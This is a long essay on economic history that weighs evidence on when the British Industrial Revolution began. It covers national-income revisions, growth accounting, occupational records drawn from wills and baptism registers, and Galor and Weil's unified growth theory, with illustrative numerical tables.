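Coal at first supplied only heat, and most land transport depended on horses until the railways. Wrigley therefore considers the Industrial Revolution complete only in the mid-nineteenth century, when steam had become the main source of mechanical power.

Tepper and Borowiecki assign coal a much smaller role, only 0.52 of the 13.19 percentage points in 1830–60. The disagreement is largely about how to value coal. O'Brien compares heat content and estimates that British coal in 1815 replaced the wood from about 15 million acres. Tepper and Borowiecki compare market prices, by which a year's firewood from one acre was worth as much as 7.6 tons of coal. At that rate, the 15 million tons of coal behind O'Brien's estimate replaced only about 2 million acres. Although prices are a good guide to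 what a little more coal was worth to its buyers, they are a poor guide to how the economy would have managed without any, since higher demand would have made wood far more expensive. Wrigley's claim is about an England without coal, so the low price of coal does not refute it.

### Dating the break in hindsight

A break defined by what came later can be dated only in hindsight, like Rostow's take-off. If wars or a shortage of new ideas had ended the stream of inventions in 1830, historians would class the spinning machines with the water mill and the horse collar, even though nothing about the years from 1760 to 1800 would be different. The patent record up to 1800 was also a weak guide to the future, because 84 percent of the microinventions that Nuvolari and colleagues counted came after that year.

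Mokyr agrees that nobody in 1815 could tell whether progress would last, but he argues that modern historians know it did and have no reason to ignore this. The term "classical antiquity" is still useful, even though few Romans thought of themselves as living in it.

This is a good answer to the charge that the break is an illusion, since a change can begin before anyone can recognize it. But it does not fix the date at 1760, because continued innovation is equally compatible with a start in 1712, when Newcomen built his engine, or with a gradual strengthening over the whole century. Mokyr accepts that no test can settle the matter, because historians have to decide whether to measure the Industrial Revolution by national income, which grew gradually, or by patents and cotton output, which grew much faster.

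## The case for slow acceleration: fast industries in a slow economy

The view that growth in British national income was gradual became standard only in the 1980s. Until then, most economic historians relied on Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who found a "crucial change" at the end of the eighteenth century. In a passage that Wrigley quotes, they wrote that output per person grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had on average earlier in the century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the figures, first separately and then together, and found no such surge. In their account, cotton and a few other industries grew very fast while most of the economy grew slowly.

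### What the revision changed

Deane and Cole estimated that output per person rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, or 0.9 percent a year. Crafts's 1985 estimates average only about 0.35 percent a year: 0.01 percent from 1760 to 1780, 0.35 from 1780 to 1801, and 0.52 from 1801 to 1831. Output per person had already grown by 0.31 percent a year between 1700 and 1760, so on Crafts's figures growth almost stopped for twenty years, returned to roughly its old rate, and rose by about half after 1801. Income per person would take about 200 years to double at Crafts's average rate, compared with just under 80 at Deane and Cole's.

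The table compares four sets of growth accounts, with all figures in percent per year. Charles Feinstein's 1981 accounts use Deane and Cole's output estimates. *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) compares them with the accounts of Crafts (1985) and Crafts and Harley (1992). The last row comes from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019), which uses Broadberry's reconstruction of output and measures labour in hours worked rather than number of workers.

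| Estimate | Output, 1760–1800 | Output, 1800–30 | Output, 1830–60 | TFP, 1760–1800 | TFP, 1800–30 | TFP, 1830–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, from Deane and Cole's output | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Crafts, 2019 (last period ends in 1856) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

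In Feinstein's accounts, output growth more than doubles after 1800 and then slows. In Crafts's latest accounts, output growth rises in steps, and TFP growth hardly changes until 1830. The four sets of accounts agree fairly well on total output before 1800 and after 1830. The revision lowered estimated growth from 1800 to 1830, when most of the surge in the older estimates occurred.

### How much weight to give to cotton

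National growth is an average of growth in the parts of the economy, weighted by their shares of output. With one fast industry whose share is s:

national growth = s × growth of the fast industry + (1 − s) × growth of the rest

Suppose the fast industry starts with 1 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 percent.

| Year | Fast industry's share of output | National growth, percent per year |
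|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 5.8% | 1.05 |
| 30 | 13.2% | 1.75 |

The national growth rate almost triples in thirty years, although each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. The acceleration comes entirely from the fast-growing industry's rising share of the economy.

The same arithmetic means that a sudden change in technology may barely show in national figures. If growth in an industry with 1 percent of national output suddenly rose from 0.5 to 10 percent, national growth would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. No estimate for the eighteenth century is precise enough to detect that. Slow national growth therefore rules out a break that transformed national income at once, but not the sudden break in invention that Mokyr defends.

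Small errors in the starting share also greatly affect estimated national growth. In the example, growth averages 0.94 percent a year over the thirty years if the starting share is 1 percent, and 1.33 percent if it is 2 percent.

Walther Hoffmann, a German economist, made an error of this kind in his 1955 index of British industrial production. He had no data for many industries. *British and European industrialization* (Harley, 2013) explains that his method implicitly gave cotton's growth rate to a group of other industries about as large as cotton itself, in effect counting cotton twice. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent, so the double counting inflated the whole index.

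*British Industrialization Before 1841* (Harley, 1982) was the first article to make this correction. It put industrial growth around 1800 about a third lower than earlier estimates had, which implied that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as large as historians had assumed.

Deane and Cole's eighteenth-century index had a different flaw, since it used foreign trade as a proxy for much of manufacturing. Harley points out that the result conflicts with evidence in their own book. Their study of individual industries shows textile output growing by only a third between 1770 and 1800, yet their index of manufacturing more than doubles. For both to be right, the less spectacular industries would have had to outgrow textiles while Arkwright's machines were spreading.

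### Which year's prices

A statistician who adds up the output of cloth, iron and bread has to value each at some set of prices. The choice of prices changes the result when one price falls much faster than the others, as cotton's did. Harley reports that by the early nineteenth century coarse cotton yarn cost about a third of its mid-eighteenth-century price, and that the price of finer yarn had fallen much further.

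Suppose that the price of the fast industry's product in the example also falls by two-thirds over the thirty years, while other prices stay the same. The quantities are as before.

| Prices used | Industry's share, year 0 | Industry's share, year 30 | National growth in year 30 | Average national growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of year 0 | 1.0% | 13.2% | 1.75% | 0.94% |
| Those of year 30 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.96% | 0.65% |

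Both rows are valid calculations. People bought so much more cloth partly because it had become cheap, and most would not have paid the old price, so the early prices overstate what the extra cloth was worth. The late prices understate it, because some buyers would have paid more than they had to. Updating the weights every year gives an average of 0.72 percent, between the two. Deane and Cole combined the sectors of the eighteenth-century economy using weights from about 1700, which is similar to the method in the upper row.

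For the nineteenth century, Deane and Cole calculated real output by dividing estimates of national income in current money by a price index, which Crafts argued was unsuitable. The choice of index can make a large difference. In a hypothetical case where money income rises by 50 percent over thirty years, real output grows by 2.6 percent a year if prices fall by 30 percent, but by 1.7 percent if they fall by only 10 percent. The gap between these two rates is about the size of the gap between Feinstein's output growth for 1800–30 and the revised rates. Broadberry's reconstruction, which does not depend on Deane and Cole's price index, supports the lower rates.

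### Productivity, industry by industry

In 1981 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked how much of Britain's productivity growth the famous industries could explain. She estimated productivity growth in each modernizing industry, multiplied it by the industry's weight in the economy, and did the same for farming. She then subtracted these contributions from the national total to find how much came from the rest of the economy. *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (Temin 1997) compares her results with later versions by Crafts and Harley. The figures are contributions to national productivity growth between 1780 and 1860, in percentage points per year.

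| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wool cloth of all kinds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **All modernizing industries** | **0.52** | **0.52** | **0.34** |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **1.19** | **0.71** | **0.55** |

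McCloskey took the national total for productivity growth from Deane and Cole, found that the famous industries supplied less than half of it, and concluded that improvement had become widespread. Crafts kept all her industry figures and changed only the total, which reduced the contribution of the rest of the economy from 0.55 to 0.07 percentage points. In Harley's version, cotton supplied about a quarter of all productivity growth, and farming supplied more than cotton.

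The evidence that the rest of the economy stagnated is a figure obtained by subtraction, so it includes all the errors in the other figures. If Crafts's total is too low by 0.2 points, the contribution of everything else is 0.27 instead of 0.07, almost four times as large. His total and Harley's already differ by 0.16 points. The table is good evidence that cotton could not have raised growth across the whole economy by itself, but weak evidence that potters, brewers and shopkeepers made no progress.

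Productivity gains in the leading industries were large. In later work, Harley and Crafts assumed that the real cost of making cotton goods fell to about a sixth of its 1770 level by 1841, which implies that productivity grew by about 2.5 percent a year. They assumed that costs in other textiles halved, which implies growth of 1 percent a year, and that productivity in metals grew by about 0.75 percent a year.

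International comparisons also suggest that factories were not the main source of Britain's wealth. Harley notes that in 1871 German manufacturing workers produced 93 percent as much as British ones, but output per worker in the whole German economy was only 60 percent of the British level. Much of the gap was in farming. Around 1840, British agriculture and mining employed 25 percent of workers and earned 25 percent of income. When other European countries reached the same income per person, they typically had 54 percent of workers in those sectors, earning only 37 percent of income. British farming had pulled ahead between the early seventeenth and the mid-eighteenth century, before the cotton mills.

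### A check from wages, rents and profits

Antràs and Voth tested the slow-growth estimates without using output figures. Like Gregory Clark, they worked from wages, rents and profits. If a day's work, a pound of capital and an acre of land all earn more in real terms than before, the economy must be getting more out of the same inputs. This gives a second formula for productivity growth:

growth of TFP = labour's share × growth of real wages + capital's share × growth of the real return on capital + land's share × growth of real rents

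Antràs and Voth found slow productivity growth from 1770 to 1860, with only a modest acceleration after 1800. Their results, based on wages and rents, agree with those based on estimates of cloth and iron production. This agreement is valuable because the two kinds of evidence have little in common, but it does not test assumptions that both methods share, such as competitive markets. Antràs and Voth's method could also miss growing rewards to inventors and entrepreneurs, which they concede would make their estimates too low. Feinstein's finding that national output grew faster than real wages gives some reason to suspect that these rewards grew, since someone other than wage earners must have received the difference.

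### What national averages may leave out

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson made the broadest attack on the gradualist view in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). They argued that the change was radical in ways that national totals don't show. Some regions industrialized while others lost their industries, and employers drew heavily on women and children and reorganized work even where there were few machines. They also rejected the division of the economy into modern and traditional sectors, since paper and wool adopted new techniques but grew slowly, while coal mining and construction grew fast with mostly traditional methods.

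Berg and Hudson also thought the growth estimates were too low. Crafts had assumed that many services grew no faster than industry, despite the expansion of transport, finance and the law. The industrial index left out glass, pottery, chemicals and much metalworking. Many innovators ran small, short-lived firms that left few records, and counting yards or tons misses improvements in quality. Berg and Hudson expected these gaps to bias the estimates downward rather than cancel out.

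A bias in this direction is plausible, but it would have to be very large to restore the surge in the older estimates. Crafts and Harley's estimate of output growth for 1801–31 is 0.8 percentage points a year below Feinstein's. If the neglected activities made up a fifth of the economy, they would have to have grown 4 points a year faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, which would have made them more than three times as large by 1831 as their estimates imply.

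Regional change and women's work need a different answer. A boom in Lancashire can transform the lives of everyone there while barely changing the national average, so Berg and Hudson's claims about Lancashire and Crafts and Harley's claims about Britain can both be true. Longer hours and more paid work by women and children raise output by adding labour, so they do not by themselves raise productivity. Crafts observes that, on Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates, working time rose so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen.

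Berg and Hudson's best argument used Crafts's own results for seven European countries. Only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial production as they industrialized. If the method finds no such rise in Germany or Russia, which both plainly changed a great deal, a smooth national trend does little to show whether an industrial revolution took place. Crafts and Harley could accept much of this. They too saw the movement of labour from farming to industry as the revolutionary part, and they still considered British growth between 1750 and 1850 historically unique, denying only that it had risen sharply within a generation.

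Other critics revised the index itself. R. V. Jackson gave fast-growing industries more weight and found a break in industrial growth as early as the 1780s. Crafts and Harley accepted his series as a possible reading of the data, although it differs little overall from the Crafts-Harley series, according to Antràs and Voth. Whether there was a break in the 1780s therefore depends on weights that historians cannot determine from the surviving evidence.

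In two articles published in 1994 and 1995, the economic historian Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs officials' estimates of cotton prices and concluded that Crafts and Harley had understated the growth of cotton output, and with it national growth. Prices affect these estimates because, where the records give only the value of cloth, historians divide by its price to find the quantity. If the value stays the same while the price halves, the quantity has doubled. Harley and Crafts defended their figures in *Cotton Textiles and Industrial Output Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1995), and Antràs and Voth report that Cuenca Esteban's prices have not been generally accepted as the better series.

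### What British exports reveal

Peter Temin, an economist at MIT, looked for signs of progress in the industries that McCloskey's subtraction could not measure. He reasoned that a country exports goods for which its productivity advantage exceeds its wage disadvantage. Suppose British wages are 1.5 times foreign wages, and British hatters produce 1.6 times as much per hour as foreign hatters. British hats are then slightly cheaper, and Britain exports them. If cotton machinery raises demand for British labour and pushes wages to 1.8 times the foreign level, hatters who have not become more productive lose their foreign customers, and Britain starts to import hats.

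If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had advanced, many British manufactures should have met this fate, but they did not. Around 1850 Britain exported £4.7 million worth of linen and over £5 million worth of hardware, cutlery and other metal goods, along with soap, glass, hats, beer and watches. Its imports were mostly food and raw materials. The share of manufactured exports other than cotton, woollens and iron fell from 44 percent in the mid-1790s to 28 percent in the mid-1830s, but rose to 36 percent in the mid-1850s. Temin concluded that improvement had been widespread.

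In *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, Harley and Crafts (2000) replied to Temin with a computer model of Britain and its trading partners. Temin's model had only one input, labour. Theirs added land, so population growth made British food more expensive and forced the country to import more of it. Cotton exports could not pay for all these imports, because foreigners would buy more cotton only at much lower prices. Britain therefore had to keep exporting other goods, many of which still sold abroad because foreign versions were poor substitutes.

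In the simulation, exports of other traded manufactures grew 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841 without any technical progress in those industries, close to the actual increase of 2.1-fold. When Harley and Crafts removed the pressure on farmland, the increase was only 1.2-fold. The model was less accurate for metal goods, whose exports grew 31-fold in the simulation but 4.5-fold in reality, and for imports of the kinds of food that Britain also grew, which rose more than twice as much as they actually did. The reply shows that Temin's evidence is compatible with narrow progress, but not that progress was narrow. A modest improvement in many trades would fit both the exports and the uncertain remainder in McCloskey's calculation.

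### Later revisions by Crafts

New evidence has since brought Crafts closer to his critics. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* (2014), he took account of research that found considerably more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. If industry already had those workers, it added fewer later, and more of its growth must have come from higher output per worker. Industrial productivity therefore grew faster than he and Harley had thought in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. But he judged his and Harley's account of national growth "basically intact".

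In Crafts's 2019 accounts, published in a journal in 2021, the main acceleration comes later. Output per hour grew by 0.25 percent a year from 1700 to 1760, not at all from 1760 to 1780, and by 0.46 percent from 1780 to 1800. Growth then slowed to 0.29 percent until 1830, when steam power still contributed almost nothing, before rising to 1.11 percent from 1830 to 1856 and 2.06 percent from 1856 to 1873. Crafts calls this a slow acceleration, which is true of the whole period, but growth in output per hour nearly quadrupled after 1830. That is hardly gradual, even allowing for his warning that the figures for hours are not very reliable.

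In a review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) also argued that a slow rise in real wages may have been a good outcome, given how fast the population was growing. In earlier centuries, population growth of that kind had pushed wages down.

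## The case for an earlier start: what occupational records show

Crafts raised his estimate of industrial productivity largely in response to a new count of workers by a University of Cambridge project. Leigh Shaw-Taylor and Tony Wrigley, the historian of coal and energy, started the project around 2001 to find out how people in Britain earned a living before there were reliable censuses. Their team concluded that men moved from farming into manufacturing mainly before 1700, about two generations before the Industrial Revolution.

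Earlier historians relied on tables that contemporaries drew up, above all Gregory King's table of English families in 1688. More than half the people in it fall into two vague groups, "laboring people and outservants" and "cottagers and paupers", whose members could have worked in almost any trade. Estimates of the share of workers in farming range from 32 percent to more than 60, depending on how historians assigned these groups. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson published the standard revision of such tables in 1982. In a 2010 seminar abstract, *The Occupational Structure of England c.1650-1871*, Shaw-Taylor calls their estimates fragile and puts the share of men in the secondary sector in the early eighteenth century at perhaps twice their figure.

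The secondary sector here means manufacturing and construction. Many researchers add mining, but the Cambridge team counts miners with farmers in the primary sector.

### From a will to a national estimate

The team uses a different source for each period. For 1381, Richard Smith took men's occupations from that year's poll tax returns, using the villages and towns that recorded them consistently. There is no estimate yet for the next two centuries. From 1601 to 1801, the main sources are wills and probate inventories, which are lists of a dead person's goods. According to Shaw-Taylor's *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, the team took a place, a date and an occupation from each of more than a million of these documents.

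Rich people left wills far more often than poor people, and farmers were about 20 times as likely to leave one as labourers. Sebastian Keibek, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, corrected for this with baptism registers, some of which recorded the occupations of fathers of every class. In parishes with both sources, he compared how often each occupation appeared in the registers and in the wills. He then used the ratio to weight that occupation in wills from parishes without such registers.

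His average weights for about 1817 were 6.7 for a shoemaker and 13.3 for a weaver, relative to 1 for a farmer. The table applies them to 130 invented wills.

| Occupation | Number of wills | Share of wills | Weight | Corrected number | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 100 | 77% | 1.0 | 100 | 27% |
| Shoemakers | 20 | 15% | 6.7 | 134 | 37% |
| Weavers | 10 | 8% | 13.3 | 133 | 36% |

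From 1813 the law required clergy to record the father's occupation at every baptism, so the registers for 1813–20 cover nearly all of England and Wales. Occupational data from 1841 onward come from censuses.

The estimate for 1601 is less secure than the later ones. Outside London, hardly any registers recorded occupations before the 1690s, so Keibek had to use weights from later periods. He checked his results against a 1608 list of men available for military service in Gloucestershire and a 1660 poll tax in part of Cheshire, and they agreed well. But two local checks are weak evidence for a national figure, and some weights changed over time. Farms were smaller in the seventeenth century, and small farmers left fewer wills, so the later weights would have undercounted them. Keibek therefore raised his estimate of the number of early farmers, and the measured shift out of farming depends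 partly on that adjustment.

### A workforce that moved before 1700

The table shows the team's estimates of how men in England and Wales were employed.

| Year | Main source | Farming | Secondary sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1381 | Poll tax | 78% | 17% |
| 1601 | Wills and inventories | 64% | 30% |
| 1701 | Wills and inventories | 47% | 43% |
| 1813–20 | Baptism registers | 42% | 42% |

In *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, Shaw-Taylor suspects that much of the rise between 1381 and 1601 came after 1550, but he cannot yet prove it. Between 1761 and 1813–20, while cotton spinning moved into mills, farming's share fell by only about one percentage point. The share then fell to 28 percent by 1851, but the men who left farming went mostly into services such as transport.

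The figures have changed slightly as the project has continued. The University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'*, a 2024 press release, reports that the share of men making goods rose from 28 to 42 percent between 1600 and 1700, almost the same increase as in the table. An older estimate by the project, based on baptism registers alone, differs more. It put the secondary sector at 37 percent around 1710, which would allow for a rise of five points over the following century.

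Textiles accounted for only about 3 of the 13 percentage points gained in the seventeenth century, growing from just over 8 percent of men to 11 percent. The building trades doubled from about 4 percent in 1600 to 8 percent in the mid-eighteenth century, and shoemaking grew from under 2 percent to 3.1 percent by the early eighteenth century. Much of this early industrialization therefore consisted of better houses and more shoes, which people buy as they become richer and craftsmen could supply with existing tools. In France, only 16 percent of men worked in the secondary sector in the early eighteenth century, according to similar estimates by Alexis Litvine.

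### Why cottage weavers count as industrial workers

The Cambridge team classifies workers by what they make. A blacksmith in a village, a weaver at home and a man in a cotton mill all belong to the secondary sector, because each makes a physical product. The team has little alternative, since a will that lists a man as a weaver rarely describes his workplace.

Counting home weavers as industrial workers also makes economic sense. Many worked for merchants who supplied the wool and sold the cloth, sometimes abroad. Shaw-Taylor describes such trades as "factories without machines spread out over hundreds of households". Half of England's manufacturing workers in 1700 lived in the countryside. If only factory hands counted as industrial, a weaver who moved from his cottage to a mill would be counted as a new industrial worker, although he had made cloth all along.

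However, the secondary sector's share of the workforce does not show when machines arrived. It was about the same in 1701 and 1817, although a spinner in 1817 might be tending hundreds of spindles. Shaw-Taylor therefore distinguishes labour-intensive industrialization, in which more output required a larger share of the workforce, from the technology-intensive kind that followed after about 1750.

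How much the new count of workers raises productivity growth in industry follows from a simple formula. For any sector:

growth of output = growth of the national workforce + growth of the sector's share + growth of output per worker

Crafts and Harley originally assumed that about a quarter of men worked in the secondary sector in the early eighteenth century. If the sector's share rose from 25 percent in 1710 to 42 percent in 1817, it grew by 0.49 percent a year. If it started at 37 percent, it grew by only 0.12 percent a year, and if it started at 42 percent, it did not grow at all. With the same estimate of industrial output, these higher starting shares raise estimated growth in output per worker by 0.37 to 0.49 percentage points a year.

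Shaw-Taylor (2026), in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, concludes that output per worker in manufacturing grew twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as Crafts and Broadberry had estimated. The earlier shift of labour into industry therefore makes the later change in technology look more abrupt. It changes estimates of national growth much less, because the men whom Crafts counted as moving from farms into industry were already in industry, and faster productivity growth there means slower growth in farming productivity.

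### Women, second jobs and declining regions

Shaw-Taylor's claim that productivity growth was twice as fast depends partly on estimates of women's work, which are the weakest part of the evidence because sources from before the 1851 census seldom recorded women's occupations. The male figures understate the seventeenth-century shift if women took up spinning as men took up weaving, but overstate it if most women were already spinning in 1601.

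Shaw-Taylor thinks that between 60 and 80 percent of adult women were in the labour force in 1760, compared with 43 percent in 1851. If nearly all men worked in both years and there were as many women as men, the number of workers per adult fell by 11 to 21 percent. Output per worker would then have risen faster than output per adult. Many of the women who stopped working had probably been spinning by hand, so industry's share of all workers, male and female, may have fallen while its output grew rapidly.

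A second objection is that many men had more than one occupation. Historians who studied probate inventories in different regions found signs of farming in roughly half to nearly nine tenths of those left by craftsmen. If a typical weaver was also a farmer, counting him only as a weaver exaggerates the size of industry.

Keibek and Shaw-Taylor replied that inventories are misleading about second occupations. A weaver with cows had more property than one without, so his family was more likely to have an inventory made. Keibek calculated that inventories exaggerate second occupations about twofold, and that wives and other members of the household did most of the extra work. This answers most of the objection, but a list of occupations cannot show how many days a year a man spent at his trade. If weavers worked more days a year in 1800 than in 1700, industry used more labour even if its share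 of workers stayed the same.

The steady national share also conceals large movements between regions. In Lancashire, industry employed 42 percent of men in 1660 and 61 percent in 1750, as the share in textiles doubled to 30 percent. Norfolk, probably the most industrial county in 1700 with 63 percent, fell to 39 percent during the eighteenth century, while farming there rose from 28 to 51 percent. Between 1761 and 1817 most counties lost industrial share, and manufacturing gathered around the coalfields of the North West and the West Midlands. (Devon appears to be an exception, but bombing in 1942 destroyed most of its wills, and Shaw-Taylor advises ignoring the result.)

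These movements support Berg and Hudson's argument that national averages obscure radical change in particular places. They also weaken any simple account of the industry of 1700 growing into that of 1800, because Norfolk's worsted weavers started well ahead but lost their lead.

### A second set of estimates

Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2017), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, tested the timing with about 415,000 English and 44,000 Welsh wills. Their correction for wealth differed from Keibek's. They measured how each sector's share changed when a larger proportion of dying men left wills, and used the pattern to predict the shares if every man had left one. Farming's share rose by about 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in the proportion of dying men who left wills.

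Occupational records show that the move out of farming in England began soon after 1600 and sped up towards the middle of the century. Farming's share of employment fell from 68 percent in 1600–19 to 52 percent in 1700–19, while industry's rose from 25 to 32 percent and then hardly changed until the 1770s. This early shift happened in England but not in Wales, where farming still employed 77 percent of men in the early eighteenth century.

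Both teams relied on wills and used the same system for classifying occupations, so their evidence is not fully independent. But Wallis and colleagues also had records of 231,552 boys apprenticed in London, which named their fathers' occupations. The share of these fathers in farming fell from 51 percent in 1600–19 to 35 percent in 1660–79. Like the wills, these records overrepresent better-off families, but their agreement with the wills makes it unlikely that a quirk in the wills produced the shift.

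Gregory Clark, Joseph Cummins and Brock Smith had reached the opposite conclusion in 2012, also using wills, finding that farming's share was stable at around 60 percent from the 1560s to the 1650s. Wallis and colleagues point out that men usually made wills near death, so wills from the 1650s describe the workforce of about 1640, when the change was only just becoming visible. Clark and his colleagues also did not adjust for London, which grew from about 80,000 people in 1550 to 400,000 in 1650 and had almost no farmers.

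The timing is therefore fairly secure, but industry's share is not. Wallis and colleagues put it at 32 percent in the early eighteenth century, well below the Cambridge figure of 43 percent, even though including mining and leaving out Wales should both raise their figure. Keibek's method is probably the better guide to the share, because he compared wills with registers that covered all classes. Wallis and colleagues had to extrapolate to full coverage from counties where 10 to 56 percent of men left wills, and they had no wills from Yorkshire and few from the Midlands.

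In the Cambridge figures, the share of men working in farming fell by 17 percentage points during the century, while the secondary sector's share rose by 13. In the other estimates, farming's share fell by 16 points, while industry's rose by 7 and services' by 8. Both show an early shift out of farming in England, but only the Cambridge figures show a shift mainly into industry.

### Whether moving workers changes the growth mode

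Moving workers into the secondary sector adds little to growth by itself. Suppose a worker there produces one and a half times as much as a worker elsewhere. Raising the sector's share of workers from 30 to 43 percent then increases output per worker by less than 6 percent, or about 0.06 percent a year over a century. This growth also stops when the shares stop changing, as they did around 1700.

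The shift matters more as a sign of what had happened on farms. In 1601 there were 1.56 working men for every man in farming, and in 1701 there were 2.13, so each farm worker was supporting about 36 percent more people. England evidently still had enough food with a smaller share of its men in farming. A famine in 1597–98 killed 1 to 2 percent of the population of England and Wales, but when harvests failed across north-western Europe in the 1690s, about 10 percent of people in Scotland and France died while apparently nobody starved in England.

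Industrial productivity may have been rising too. Wallis and colleagues estimate that output per worker in industry grew by 0.90 percent a year from the 1630s to the 1700s, about the same rate as Broadberry's estimate for 1759–1851. But the textile trade was in a slump in the 1630s, and they find almost no growth between the 1530s and the 1700s.

These gains show that the English economy was already changing well before 1760, but they are not a new growth mode, which would require sustained growth at a different rate. Labour-intensive industrialization has a limit, because workers cannot keep moving into workshops when some are still needed to grow food. Holland had gone further much earlier, with 60 percent of its workers already in industry and services in 1514, yet its growth slowed in the late seventeenth century.

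## The case for an intermediate stage: the post-Malthusian regime

Growth theorists place a separate stage, the post-Malthusian regime, between the Malthusian economy and modern growth. In this stage, income per person and population growth rise together, as they did in Britain around 1800. British income per person kept rising slowly, unlike in a Malthusian economy. The British were also marrying younger and having more children, whereas in modern rich countries higher income goes with small families.

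The post-Malthusian stage comes from unified growth theory, which tries to explain stagnation, transition and modern growth with a single model. Galor and Weil (1997) built the first such model in *Population, Technology, and Growth* and published the final version in 2000. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, explains why this was hard. He sees no sign that a great shock ended stagnation. Yet stagnation had survived plagues and inventions for thousands of years, so it must have been a stable equilibrium, a state to which an economy returns after a disturbance. An economy cannot drift gradually out of such a state. The solution was a model in which slow background changes eventually make the equilibrium disappear.

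### Children, schooling and new technology

The equations here follow Galor's later, slightly simpler notation. Output depends on labour and land:

Y = Hᵅ(AX)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, H is labour adjusted for skill, X is the fixed supply of land, and A is the level of technology. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to land. With L workers, each has "effective resources" of x = AX/L, which change from one generation to the next:

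next generation's x = x × (1 + g) ÷ n

Here g is the growth of technology over a generation and n is the number of children per parent. Each child in the model has one parent, so n = 1 keeps the population constant. If technology and population both grow by 10 percent, resources per worker stay the same.

Parents divide their time between work and children. Each child takes up a share τ of a parent's time, plus a share e for education. Parents value their own consumption c, the number of children, and each child's skill h′:

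u = c¹⁻ᵞ(nh′)ᵞ, where c cannot fall below c̃

The weight γ shows how much parents care about children, and c̃ is subsistence. If z is what a parent could earn by working all the time, the share of time that goes to children is:

n(τ + e) = 1 − c̃/z, when z is below c̃/(1 − γ)

n(τ + e) = γ, when z is above it

Poor parents work just long enough to reach subsistence and give the rest of their time to children. When their earnings rise, they reach subsistence sooner, so they have more children. Richer parents spend a constant share of their time on children and consume the extra income. The table shows the results for c̃ = 75, γ = 0.25 and τ = 0.2, which put the line between poor and richer parents at an income of 100.

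| Potential income | Education time per child | Share of time spent on children | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 93.75 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 150 | 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 25% | 1.00 |

The last two rows differ only in education, which makes each child more expensive. Galor and Weil based the decision to educate on an argument from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods never change, but when methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date and schooling helps people adapt. Parents in the model therefore provide no education until g passes a threshold, then provide more as g rises further. Their income does not affect this choice.

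Technology, in turn, depends on education and on the size of the population:

g = g(e, L)

A larger population has more ideas, buys more of what inventors make, and spreads new methods faster. Educated people are more likely to improve on existing technology.

### How a stable equilibrium disappears

While the population is small, technology advances too slowly to make schooling worthwhile, and each improvement raises the population rather than living standards. But the larger population speeds up technological progress a little, and eventually its rate, g, passes the threshold at which schooling becomes worthwhile.

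Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10 percent per generation. Each percentage point above it leads, through schooling, to 2 more points in the next generation, up to a maximum of 30. Population growth alone adds half a point per generation.

| Generation | Technical progress from population size | Added by schooling | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0 | 9.5% |
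| 3 | 10.0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 0 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 1.0 | 12.0% |
| 6 | 11.5% | 4.0 | 15.5% |
| 7 | 12.0% | 11.0 | 23.0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 26.0 | 38.5% |
| 9 | 13.0% | 30.0 | 43.0% |

The contribution of population size to progress rises by half a point each generation, yet total progress more than triples between generations 5 and 8. Before then, the economy is stable. If a run of lucky inventions raised progress to 10.2 percent in generation 1, schooling would add 0.4 points in generation 2, for a total of 9.9 percent, and the boost would die out. After generation 4, the economy speeds up even without lucky inventions.

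A slow cause can thus produce a quick change, but how quick depends on the size of the effects involved. If each point above the threshold led to 1.2 more points instead of 2, the same acceleration would take about six generations instead of three. With generations of 25 to 35 years, that is nearly two centuries instead of roughly one. Galor and Weil specify the direction of each effect but not its size, so their model is compatible with both a fairly sharp break and a slow acceleration.

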